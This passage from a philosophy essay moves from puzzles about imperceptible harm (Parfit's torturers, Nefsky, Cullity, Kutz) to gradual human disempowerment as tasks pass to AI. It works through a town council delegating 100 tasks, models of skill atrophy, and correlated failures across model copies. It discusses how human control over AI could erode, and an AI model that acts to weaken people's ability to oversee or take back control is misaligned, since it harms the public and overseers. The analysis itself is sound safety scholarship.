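Spiekermann's own proposal lies between the two. He looks for the smallest sets of acts that together make a difference the victim can feel. Suppose the victim never notices one extra switch but always notices two. A torturer adds to the expected harm, in Spiekermann's sense, if there is some chance that both members of such a pair flip their switches and some chance that neither does. This keeps the probabilities that security leaves out, and explains why the last torturer may act once the other 999 have finished. But the proposal is only a sketch, and it isn't obvious how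 to calculate an amount of expected harm from it. Among a thousand torturers, each belongs to 999 pairs, and adding up the harm done by every pair would count the same pain many times over.

### Fairness to the other contributors

Fairness to the other contributors is a different kind of reason to contribute. Garrett Cullity argues that the people with water have a collective obligation to relieve the men's thirst, and that it is unfair to leave the others to meet it. On this view, each person should contribute their pint whether or not it makes a difference.

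For the torturers, this account works only if most of them behave well. Nefsky supposes that each would get fifty dollars for turning up the dial. A torturer who takes the money when nearly all the others refuse it exploits their restraint. But if they all take it, none of them is unfair to the others, and Cullity accepts that a collective obligation gives an individual no duty of fairness until others have begun to act on it. The account therefore provides no objection to what the torturers do in the case Parfit actually described, where every one of them turns the switch.

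Glover rejected the appeal to fairness for another reason, which is that staying home from an election does not leave other voters with more to do. If eight people could push a car up a hill and six would be enough, anyone who sits out does make the others push harder. Nefsky thinks Cullity can answer this, since it may be unfair to exempt yourself from a shared task even if nobody else has to do more. She asks whether adding a pint counts as doing any of the task. She imagines that the people pushing the car are joined by an adult called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing would not move the car any faster or make it any easier for the others. It would be odd to tell him to push as his fair share of the work.

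One could reply that the thirsty men's case is different because their helpers are all like Small. If thousands of Smalls had to move the car, and could do it only if most of them pushed, each would seem to be doing a fair share by pushing. Nefsky agrees, but she takes this to show that each push would then be of some use, so the point about fair shares depends on her view about helping.

On a simpler appeal to fairness, you should give up your pint because the others have given up theirs. But you could satisfy that demand by pouring your pint into the sand. Nefsky takes this to show that the appeal doesn't explain what is wrong with keeping the water, because the explanation should have something to do with the thirsty men, and equality among the people with pints doesn't.

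The charge seems right about the simpler appeal, but it is less damaging to Cullity, because the collective obligation in his account does come from the men's thirst. His account fails only if one pint does nothing to meet that obligation, which he and Nefsky both want to deny.

### Complicity and Kantian tests

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that if you act with the intention of doing your part in a joint project, the project is partly yours, and you are accountable for its results even if your own part made no difference. Suppose two friends go on a picnic, and one spreads the blanket on a flower bed while the other is fetching the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks damaged nothing but may still owe the gardener an apology.

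Torturers who set out together to hurt their victims are plainly complicit on this view. But Nefsky notes that someone can owe a response without having acted wrongly, as the friend with the drinks does. Kutz could answer that the torturers, unlike that friend, can expect their joint project to do harm. A harder case for Kutz is the torturer who turns the dial only because he wants the fifty dollars and has worked out that turning it makes no difference. He may not intend to take part in any torture, just as drivers don't usually intend to take part in global warming.

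Kutz sometimes counts an act as someone's part because of what it expresses, such as solidarity. This reason for giving a pint of water doesn't depend on whether the pint helps. But a T-shirt declaring support for the thirsty men would express solidarity just as well, so people who wore one and kept their water would have done everything this reason requires.

Kantian ethics does not judge acts by the difference they make, but it may still not explain why an imperceptible contribution is wrong. One version of Kant's principle forbids treating a person merely as a means, which would condemn a torturer who uses his victims' suffering to earn fifty dollars. But if his turn of the dial contributes nothing to their suffering, it is hard to say how he is using them.

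Another version asks whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. Nefsky finds that the answer depends heavily on how one describes the principle. "Keep my pint for myself" passes, because the people with water would be fine if nobody gave any away. "Refrain from helping those in need" is one of Kant's examples of a principle that fails, but it describes keeping a pint only if giving the pint would have helped. The Kantian tests, like complicity, may therefore need something like Nefsky's account of helping to show that anyone acts wrongly.

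### How strong the reasons are

Suppose a torturer would get half a unit of pleasure from turning the switch. To decide whether that pleasure justifies turning it, he needs to know how strong the reason against turning it is, and most of these accounts imply only that there is such a reason.

Dividing the total harm equally among a thousand torturers with a thousand victims makes each torturer responsible for one person's agony. That figure is plausible, but the same method gives the wrong answer about the miners. Parfit's principle about sets implies only that an act *may* be wrong. Petersson mentions a reading of John Stuart Mill on which the rightness of an act depends on how much happiness a process would produce if completed and how much of the process is complete. A similar view might assign each torturer a thousandth of the total harm, which is again an equal share, but Petersson leaves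 open how to weigh a tendency against an act's other effects.

Gunnemyr and Touborg set aside how strong these reasons are, and their strength can't be determined from the security numbers alone, because one more switch raises security by a step whether the series ends in agony or in a mild itch. Multiplying each step by the whole agony would count that agony a thousand times, and dividing the result by a thousand would bring back equal shares.

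Fairness and complicity do allow for degrees, but these may not be the right ones. How unfair it is to keep a pint presumably depends on what the other donors have given up, which doesn't change if the men become twice as thirsty. Kutz ranks what the picnicker owes between what people owe for faultless harms and what they owe for harms that are their fault, but this ranking doesn't give an amount.

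Nefsky answers that a reason of this kind shapes an obligation over time. In her example, Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies off for frequent weekends away and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, almost always walks, cycles or takes public transport, and very occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. Nefsky thinks that Lavish is doing something wrong and Green is not. But one of Green's drives may produce exactly as much carbon dioxide, and give exactly as much pleasure, as one of Lavish's, so if expected difference determines whether a drive is wrong, both drives are wrong or neither is. Nefsky argues that views based on complicity have the same problem.

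She suggests that this is because the obligation is imperfect. In Kant's ethics, an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, leaves some freedom about when and how much to do. Nefsky uses the term more broadly, for any obligation to avoid a collectively harmful kind of act enough of the time. Lavish breaks this obligation by what she does over the years, while Green can drive to the woods now and then and still keep it. Nefsky thinks each avoided drive makes some progress towards a less damaged climate, but so little depends on any one drive that forbidding them all would be too strict.

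A consequentialist may answer that Green's drive is also slightly wrong, and that Lavish does the same thing far more often. This reply is reasonable if one already accepts the theory. But Nefsky wants an account that matches what most people believe about the two women, and most people don't seem to believe that Green has done anything wrong.

An imperfect obligation fits driving much better than torture. A man who turns the switch once can hardly excuse it by saying that he refrains on every other day. Nefsky allows that some collective harms, possibly including those from factory-farmed meat, may call for a stricter duty. She also notes that an obligation to do one's fair share can be strict where there is only one chance to act, as in an election. But fairness gives each torturer a strict obligation to refrain only if enough of the others are refraining.

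## Whether human control erodes without a threshold as tasks pass to AI

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of their societies much as the lawn loses its beauty, through a long series of acts that each seem harmless. These acts are delegations, in which a person or human institution passes a task or decision to an AI system, as when a firm lets software choose its suppliers or a ministry lets it draft regulations.

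In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue at length that people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power, and without the deliberate misuse or sudden takeover that discussions of AI catastrophe usually involve. They warn that "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts" might produce an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems".

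Their argument starts from the reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people's interests. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than the deliberate steering. They point to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the police, every state could be in that position.

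Nobody has to intend this outcome. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pattern in private life, where people let AI navigate, remember and decide for them, and each delegation seems rational on its own. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models part of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user does best by delegating without checking the results, although everyone would be better off if everyone checked.

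Personal AI agents are making it an everyday habit to delegate errands and online tasks. In autumn 2026, weeks after Meta launched its agent Muse, more than 3 million people were prompting it at least once a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out resistance. In these accounts, all the feedback loops make the loss of human control worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, so events could branch or reverse.

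This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure on one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the politicians who might have stopped them. But Jedlička's point does weaken the comparison with the torture machine, where nobody ever turns a switch back. People who notice and resent one delegation might take several tasks back. Losses too small to notice are the least likely to provoke anyone, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control over weapons might go undetected until people have already ceded their authority.

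### A council with 100 tasks

Suppose a town council hands 100 tasks to AI systems, one at a time, starting with taking the minutes and ending with drafting the budget. At first, the residents govern the town through the councillors they elect. By the end, the councillors still meet and vote, but they approve whatever the systems propose and could not run the town without them.

If this change counts as 100 units of harm and each delegation saves the council money worth 0.8 units, all 100 delegations together save only 80 units, so the council should not make them all. Where it should stop depends on how the harm grows, and there are three ways to understand that.

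The loss may be graded, so that people's decisions shape the town a little less each time a task passes to AI. It may be stepped, so that the harm occurs when the council gives up one particular power. Or it may be vague, because the harm depends on whether the residents govern the town, and there are borderline cases of governing a town.

The table shows the harm that one delegation adds on each reading. On the graded reading, when the council has delegated k tasks, each one does k/100 units of harm, because the council gets worse at spotting errors as it loses practice. The total harm is k × k/100. On the stepped reading, the 70th task is deciding whether to renew the AI contract. On the vague reading, the residents clearly govern the town with up to 40 tasks delegated and clearly don't with 60 or more. This gives 20 sharpenings, with cutoffs from the 41st delegation to the 60th.

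| Reading | 10th delegation | 50th delegation | 70th delegation | 90th delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Stepped | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Vague | 0 | 100 on one sharpening, 0 on 19 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the torturers, the council knows exactly how many tasks it has already delegated, so it can't average over every number from 0 to 99 as a torturer can. But the council makes all 100 choices itself, as Quinn's self-torturer does, so it can plan the whole series instead of comparing each step only with the one before.

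### Influence that shrinks with every task

Much of what gives people control comes in degrees. A council can have more or fewer officers who could do a job unaided, and those officers can overrule an AI system more or less often. Skills also fade by degrees. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of experienced endoscopists, whose detection rate for precancerous growths fell by 21 per cent when they worked without AI after 12 weeks of using it. It also cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than other students in an exam taken without it.

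On the graded reading, the council's best plan is to stop after 40 tasks, when it has saved 32 units and done 16 units of harm, for a net gain of 16. The 41st delegation would do 0.81 units of harm, slightly more than it would save.

The result is worse if 100 separate departments each control one task and consider only their own. A department that delegates when 40 others have already done so expects 0.41 units of harm to its own task and 0.8 units of savings, so it delegates. It ignores the 0.4 units of harm it does to the other 40 tasks by leaving the town with fewer people who can spot mistakes. Departments keep delegating until 80 tasks are delegated, when the savings and the harm are both 64 units, so the town gains nothing overall.

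*Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of reliance on AI, treats a population's ability to check what AI systems produce as a public good, so someone who gives up practising a skill harms everyone else. This would explain how individually reasonable delegations could add up to a bad result. Each delegation does definite harm, but much of it falls on people who had no say in it.

The test for vague harm supports this reading in many cases. Once we know who made every decision in the town, how often people overruled the systems, how the residents fared and how long people would need to take back each task, we often have only to decide whether to call the residents "in control".

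Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, and the test applies differently to each. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems can pay more for land and energy. The harm then consists of things like hunger and cold, which are equally bad however vague it is who is in control. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. Loss of control is a larger part of this harm, so it matters more whether control comes in definite amounts.

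It is not clear that human control erodes without a threshold as tasks pass to AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they say that the scale is not calibrated and has no universal threshold. The number also does not show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest. Kulveit and colleagues propose more specific measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, but "primarily" is also vague.

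Control also has several dimensions. Suppose the council gives up deciding on school places but gains a veto over road schemes. The residents may then have neither more control than before, nor less, nor exactly the same amount. Such parity is plausible here, though it was hard to believe in for neighbouring levels of pain.

If the council only gave tasks up, parity would not make its delegations harmless, because each one would reduce its control in one respect and increase it in none. But delegating a task usually brings some gain too. An officer who no longer has to sort planning applications can spend the morning talking to the people who object to them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, similarly holds that deferring to an AI is disempowering only if it leaves people with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really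 their own. Some of the 100 delegations could therefore increase the residents' control, even if most reduce it.

### Losing a veto

Some powers are all-or-nothing. The council either can or can't end its AI contract by majority vote, and the law either does or doesn't require a person to sign an eviction order. Such powers plausibly matter most. As long as the councillors can end the contract, voters can elect people who will take the other tasks back.

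On this reading, the council's tasks are very unlike the switches on the torture machine, where only the number flipped matters. The harm depends on which tasks the council delegates, and it can identify the dangerous one by reading the contract. It could keep the decision about renewal, delegate the other 99 tasks and save 79.2 units without doing any harm. If control always worked like this, imperceptible contributions would pose no puzzle, and the practical advice would be to find the few powers that matter and keep them.

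People can formally keep a power after losing the ability to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still vote and hold formal authority, but actual power has moved to systems that are indifferent to whether people take part. Kulveit and colleagues likewise imagine politicians who nominally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

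The same could happen to the council. Suppose it keeps the legal right to end the contract, but officers gradually retire and it does not replace them, until nobody in the town hall can run the buses or work out who is owed housing benefit. Ending the contract would then be so disruptive that no sensible councillor would vote for it, and the council would have lost the practical power to end it.

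The town's loss of self-government looks graded even if it is made up of many small, hidden steps. Given everything else about the town, there may be an exact number of trained officers below which the buses would stop running on the day the contract ended. Chappell said something similar about the fish in the lake. But a day without buses is not a loss of self-government. Whether the council could cope depends on how many days the buses would be off the road and what the residents would put up with.

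The view that control is lost in steps therefore fits laws, contracts and single irreversible acts better than it fits practical influence. A council that guarded only its formal powers could lose most of its control while those powers stayed intact.

### When it is unclear who is in charge

"The residents govern the town" is clearly a vague description, but that alone doesn't make the harm vague. After the council's 50th delegation, an AI system allocates school places, and an officer signs each decision and changes about three in a thousand. If what matters is how the children fare and whether their parents can get a bad decision changed, then no important question remains once we know those two things. But many people value self-government for its own sake, and would object to a wise and kindly dictator even if the schools were just as good. They could know exactly what the officer and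 the system do and still wonder whether the residents govern the town, and so whether the residents have lost something valuable. Their question is more like Nefsky's question about the fair division of water than the one about the fish.

There may also be no answer to find. Philosophers often hold that people create social facts through their rules and practices. For example, a piece of paper counts as money because of how people treat it. Richardson (2024), in *Social construction and indeterminacy*, argues that some social facts are indeterminate because there is indeterminacy in how people construct them. On his view, this indeterminacy is in the world itself.

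The school places example shows how this might work. The council's rules put the officer in charge, but everyday practice suggests that the AI system is, since its decisions almost always stand. Parents are divided, with some complaining to the officer and others to the company that supplies the system. If being in charge depends on rules, practice and acceptance together, and nothing settles how much each counts, then nothing settles who is in charge. Further investigation could not resolve the question, because all the relevant facts are already known.

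Russell and the philosopher David Lewis dismissed the idea of indeterminacy in the world as confused or unintelligible. Schirripa (2026), in *Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, thinks later work has largely shown that the idea is coherent, and regards the social world as a promising but little-explored place to look for such indeterminacy. The question of who is in charge is a better candidate than the number of fish in a lake, because people's rules and attitudes help determine who is in charge, and they may not cover the case.

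Even so, this does not show that control can disappear without any delegation making things worse. On Barnes and Williams's account of an unsettled world, it is determinate that some delegation ends the residents' rule, so No Threshold is still false. Self-government may also come in degrees, even if people value it for its own sake. It makes sense to say that one town governs itself more fully than another, and a resident who cares about self-government will presumably care about that difference. The vague reading is right only if what matters is whether the town governs itself at all, and most people who value self-government seem to care about more than that.

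If the vague reading is right, the council can still make a sensible plan. Stopping at 40 delegations saves 32 units and does no harm on any sharpening. Going on to 50 would save another 8 units, but on half the sharpenings it would do 100 units of harm. Stopping at 40 forgoes at most 15.2 units, the amount the next 19 delegations would save if the cutoff were at the 60th. Giving up 15.2 units to rule out a loss of 100 seems worthwhile, although supervaluationism alone doesn't imply this.

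Firms and governments that decide separately can't plan the series like this. They are more like the thousand strangers who come to the torture machine one at a time, and each can say that its own delegation is better on nearly every sharpening. But each delegation brings the loss of control one step closer, wherever the cutoff is, so the security account would give each firm or government a reason to hold back, though it is uncertain how strong that reason would be.

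### Whether irreversibility restores a threshold

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose influence and never be able to regain it. Even if the loss has no threshold, it may seem that its becoming irreversible must have one, because there must be a last moment at which people could still have turned back.

There would be such a moment if "irreversible" meant that nothing anyone could do would restore control. But Kulveit and colleagues write "*effectively* irreversible", and Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no *realistic* means of restoring it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control would not meet their definition. Whether a way back is realistic depends on how long it would take, what it would cost and how likely it is to work. "Realistic" is vague in all these respects, so irreversibility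 defined this way also has borderline cases.

A more useful question, which Sienicki and Sienicki also ask, is how likely people are to recover their influence. Suppose the council has a 95 per cent chance of ever regaining control after 49 delegations and a 94 per cent chance after 50. If a permanent loss would do 100 units of harm, the 50th delegation adds one unit of expected harm. Different definitions of regaining control may give different probabilities, but if the 50th delegation lowers the probability under all of them, it adds expected harm whichever definition is used. The risk of irreversible loss then rises by degrees, whether or not there is a point of no return.

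Park and colleagues do claim to have found a threshold. In their mathematical model, H is people's skill at a set of tasks, from 0 to 1, and D is the fraction of the work they delegate. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

In Park and colleagues' model, people learn through practice, building on the skill they already have, and forget faster as they delegate more. The model includes a small number, ε, set at 0.01, so that people can relearn a skill they have lost completely. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate.

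In Park and colleagues' simulations, people keep most of their skill while K, a measure of the AI's capability, is below 0.80. Long-run average skill is 0.59 when K is 0.85, but only 0.16 when K is 0.90. Park and colleagues call a K of about 0.85 the critical threshold, but it is only the point where the curve is steepest, and it ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 when they change the model's other parameters. A steep decline can be very dangerous without a sharp threshold. And because K doesn't measure how many tasks people have delegated, even an exact threshold for K would not identify one delegation that made the difference.

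The model's irreversibility is also a matter of degree, because recovery takes longer as skill fades but does not suddenly become impossible at any level of skill. Park and colleagues say that people who have lost nearly all their skill cannot recover it on any practical timescale. Relearning does start very slowly, at about a twenty-fifth of the speed it reaches when people have half their full skill. But the equation implies that if people stopped delegating altogether, going from no skill to half would take roughly four times as long as going from a quarter to half. In the model, people stay dependent largely because the AI is so much better than they are that they never choose to stop delegating.

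### What counts as one contribution

So far this section has treated each delegation as one act. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou suggested in 2006 that small acts can be grouped differently. As Spiekermann explains her point, one short drive may have no perceptible effect, but it is part of a larger act, such as all the driving the person does in a year, which may well have perceptible effects. A consequentialist who finds it hard to criticise the single drive can still criticise the year's driving. Spiekermann thinks this is the right approach to emissions, but it does not help with torturers who each press a button only once, because their single presses are not part of any larger act of that kind by the same person.

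Grouping the tasks makes the council's decision much easier. A single programme to delegate all 100 tasks does 100 units of harm and saves 80 on all three readings. It takes the town from clearly governing itself to clearly not doing so, so it doesn't matter where the boundary lies or whether there is one.

Any set of acts can be called a group, even the acts of a thousand strangers, so a grouping needs a reason. Grouping a driver's trips makes sense because one person can decide about all of them. The same reasoning suggests that we should group delegations of tasks to AI when a single choice controls them.

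A single choice about an AI system can have enormous effects because all copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The copies therefore tend to act alike in similar situations. If a developer trains a model to finish tasks without asking for approval, the change affects every copy, and in an agent with as many users as Muse, it could affect millions of people within a week. A single update could move many institutions from one side of a vague range to the other, so the developer can't use the no-difference argument, which assumes that one's own act raises the level by exactly one.

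It is harder to say what one copy contributes when it accepts one task. The copy causes only its own response, but if it has good reason to accept, so do the other copies in the same position, and they will probably accept too. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take account of choices that match its own but it does not cause. The developer does cause the copies' responses, so we can evaluate the developer without settling this question. The copies receive different instructions in different settings, so they don't all do the same thing, but they share something like a policy about which tasks to accept, from whom and with what checks.

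Considering the delegations together doesn't show that such a policy is wrong, because the benefits add up along with the harms. If each delegation does 1 unit of harm and 1.2 units of good, a million of them do a million units of harm and 1.2 million units of good. When effects are proportional, judging the policy gives the same answer as judging a single act. It gives a different answer when a million acts together have an effect more than a million times as large as that of any one act alone.

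Failures that happen together may be like that. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) assigns each AI action a probability of contributing to an irreversible loss, so the total risk rises with the number of actions. Suppose the probability is one in a million for each of a million actions. If the failures are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one, but very little chance of more than a handful. Now suppose the actions are taken by copies of one AI, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the copies share a flaw that makes every action fail. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but in the second case any failure would mean that all million actions failed together.

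A town can usually repair one failure with help from its neighbours, but not if every neighbour has the same failure on the same day. Identical copies of an AI therefore make the stepped reading more plausible for society as a whole than for one council. A single event could leave many institutions unable to take their tasks back, even if each had delegated them gradually.

### What developers' documents ask of a model

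If the developer's policy is what matters, one relevant document is the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announces a version organised around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm involves accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

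How far these values address a gradual loss of control depends on whether one applies them to single acts or to policies. If a model takes over one council's planning applications, the foreseeable consequence is that the council processes them faster. If models do this in every town, it may be foreseeable that towns will become unable to manage without them. Similarly, a model might help each of its users understand and choose better, while they all lose the influence that came from employers and governments needing their work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that societies could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its specification exactly.

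OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains an earlier version of the Spec, suggests that a model should not turn tasks down to protect human control. OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

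This division of labour seems right in the council's case. A model that refused the 50th task to keep people in charge would be overruling the elected councillors about how to run their own town. But somebody still has to consider the combined effect of all the delegations. If models shouldn't do this, the job falls to the companies that train them and the public institutions that hand over the tasks.

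Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, says that humanity need not get everything about the transition to advanced AI right, but does need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes. This is good guidance for a stepped loss, because it distinguishes the decision about renewing the contract from the other 99 tasks. It is harder to apply to a graded loss, in which the council could recover from any one delegation but perhaps not from all of them.

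### What it costs to keep tasks

Delegation can still be worthwhile. On the graded reading, a council that delegated nothing would give up a net gain of 16 units. Delegation can also have benefits other than saving money. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which delegating to autonomous but constrained agents helped people, and a simulation of a shared-risk problem in which choosing a ready-made agent was the best option in the long run.

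People can delegate a task without giving up all control over it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes continuously running agents whose users define what they may do on their own, with a separate check before they act. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting its product this way. Still, a user gives up less control to an agent that must ask before spending money than to one that need not, so counting delegated tasks may exaggerate how much control people have lost.

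Refusing to delegate can even reduce human influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI usually sacrifice something valuable, which gives people a reason to get around them. If only some countries accept such limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. They therefore expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, and think lasting ones would need international coordination.

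A task can also be shared with AI rather than kept or given up entirely. Park and colleagues cite a version of the exam study in which the AI gave students hints without the answers, and the students' scores did not fall. In Park and colleagues' own simulations, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserved 92 per cent more skill than the baseline. The council could delegate all 100 tasks but have officers do each one by hand one week in five. This would reduce the savings from 80 units to 64, so it would be better than stopping at 40 tasks only if the practice reduced the harm from 100 units to less than 48.
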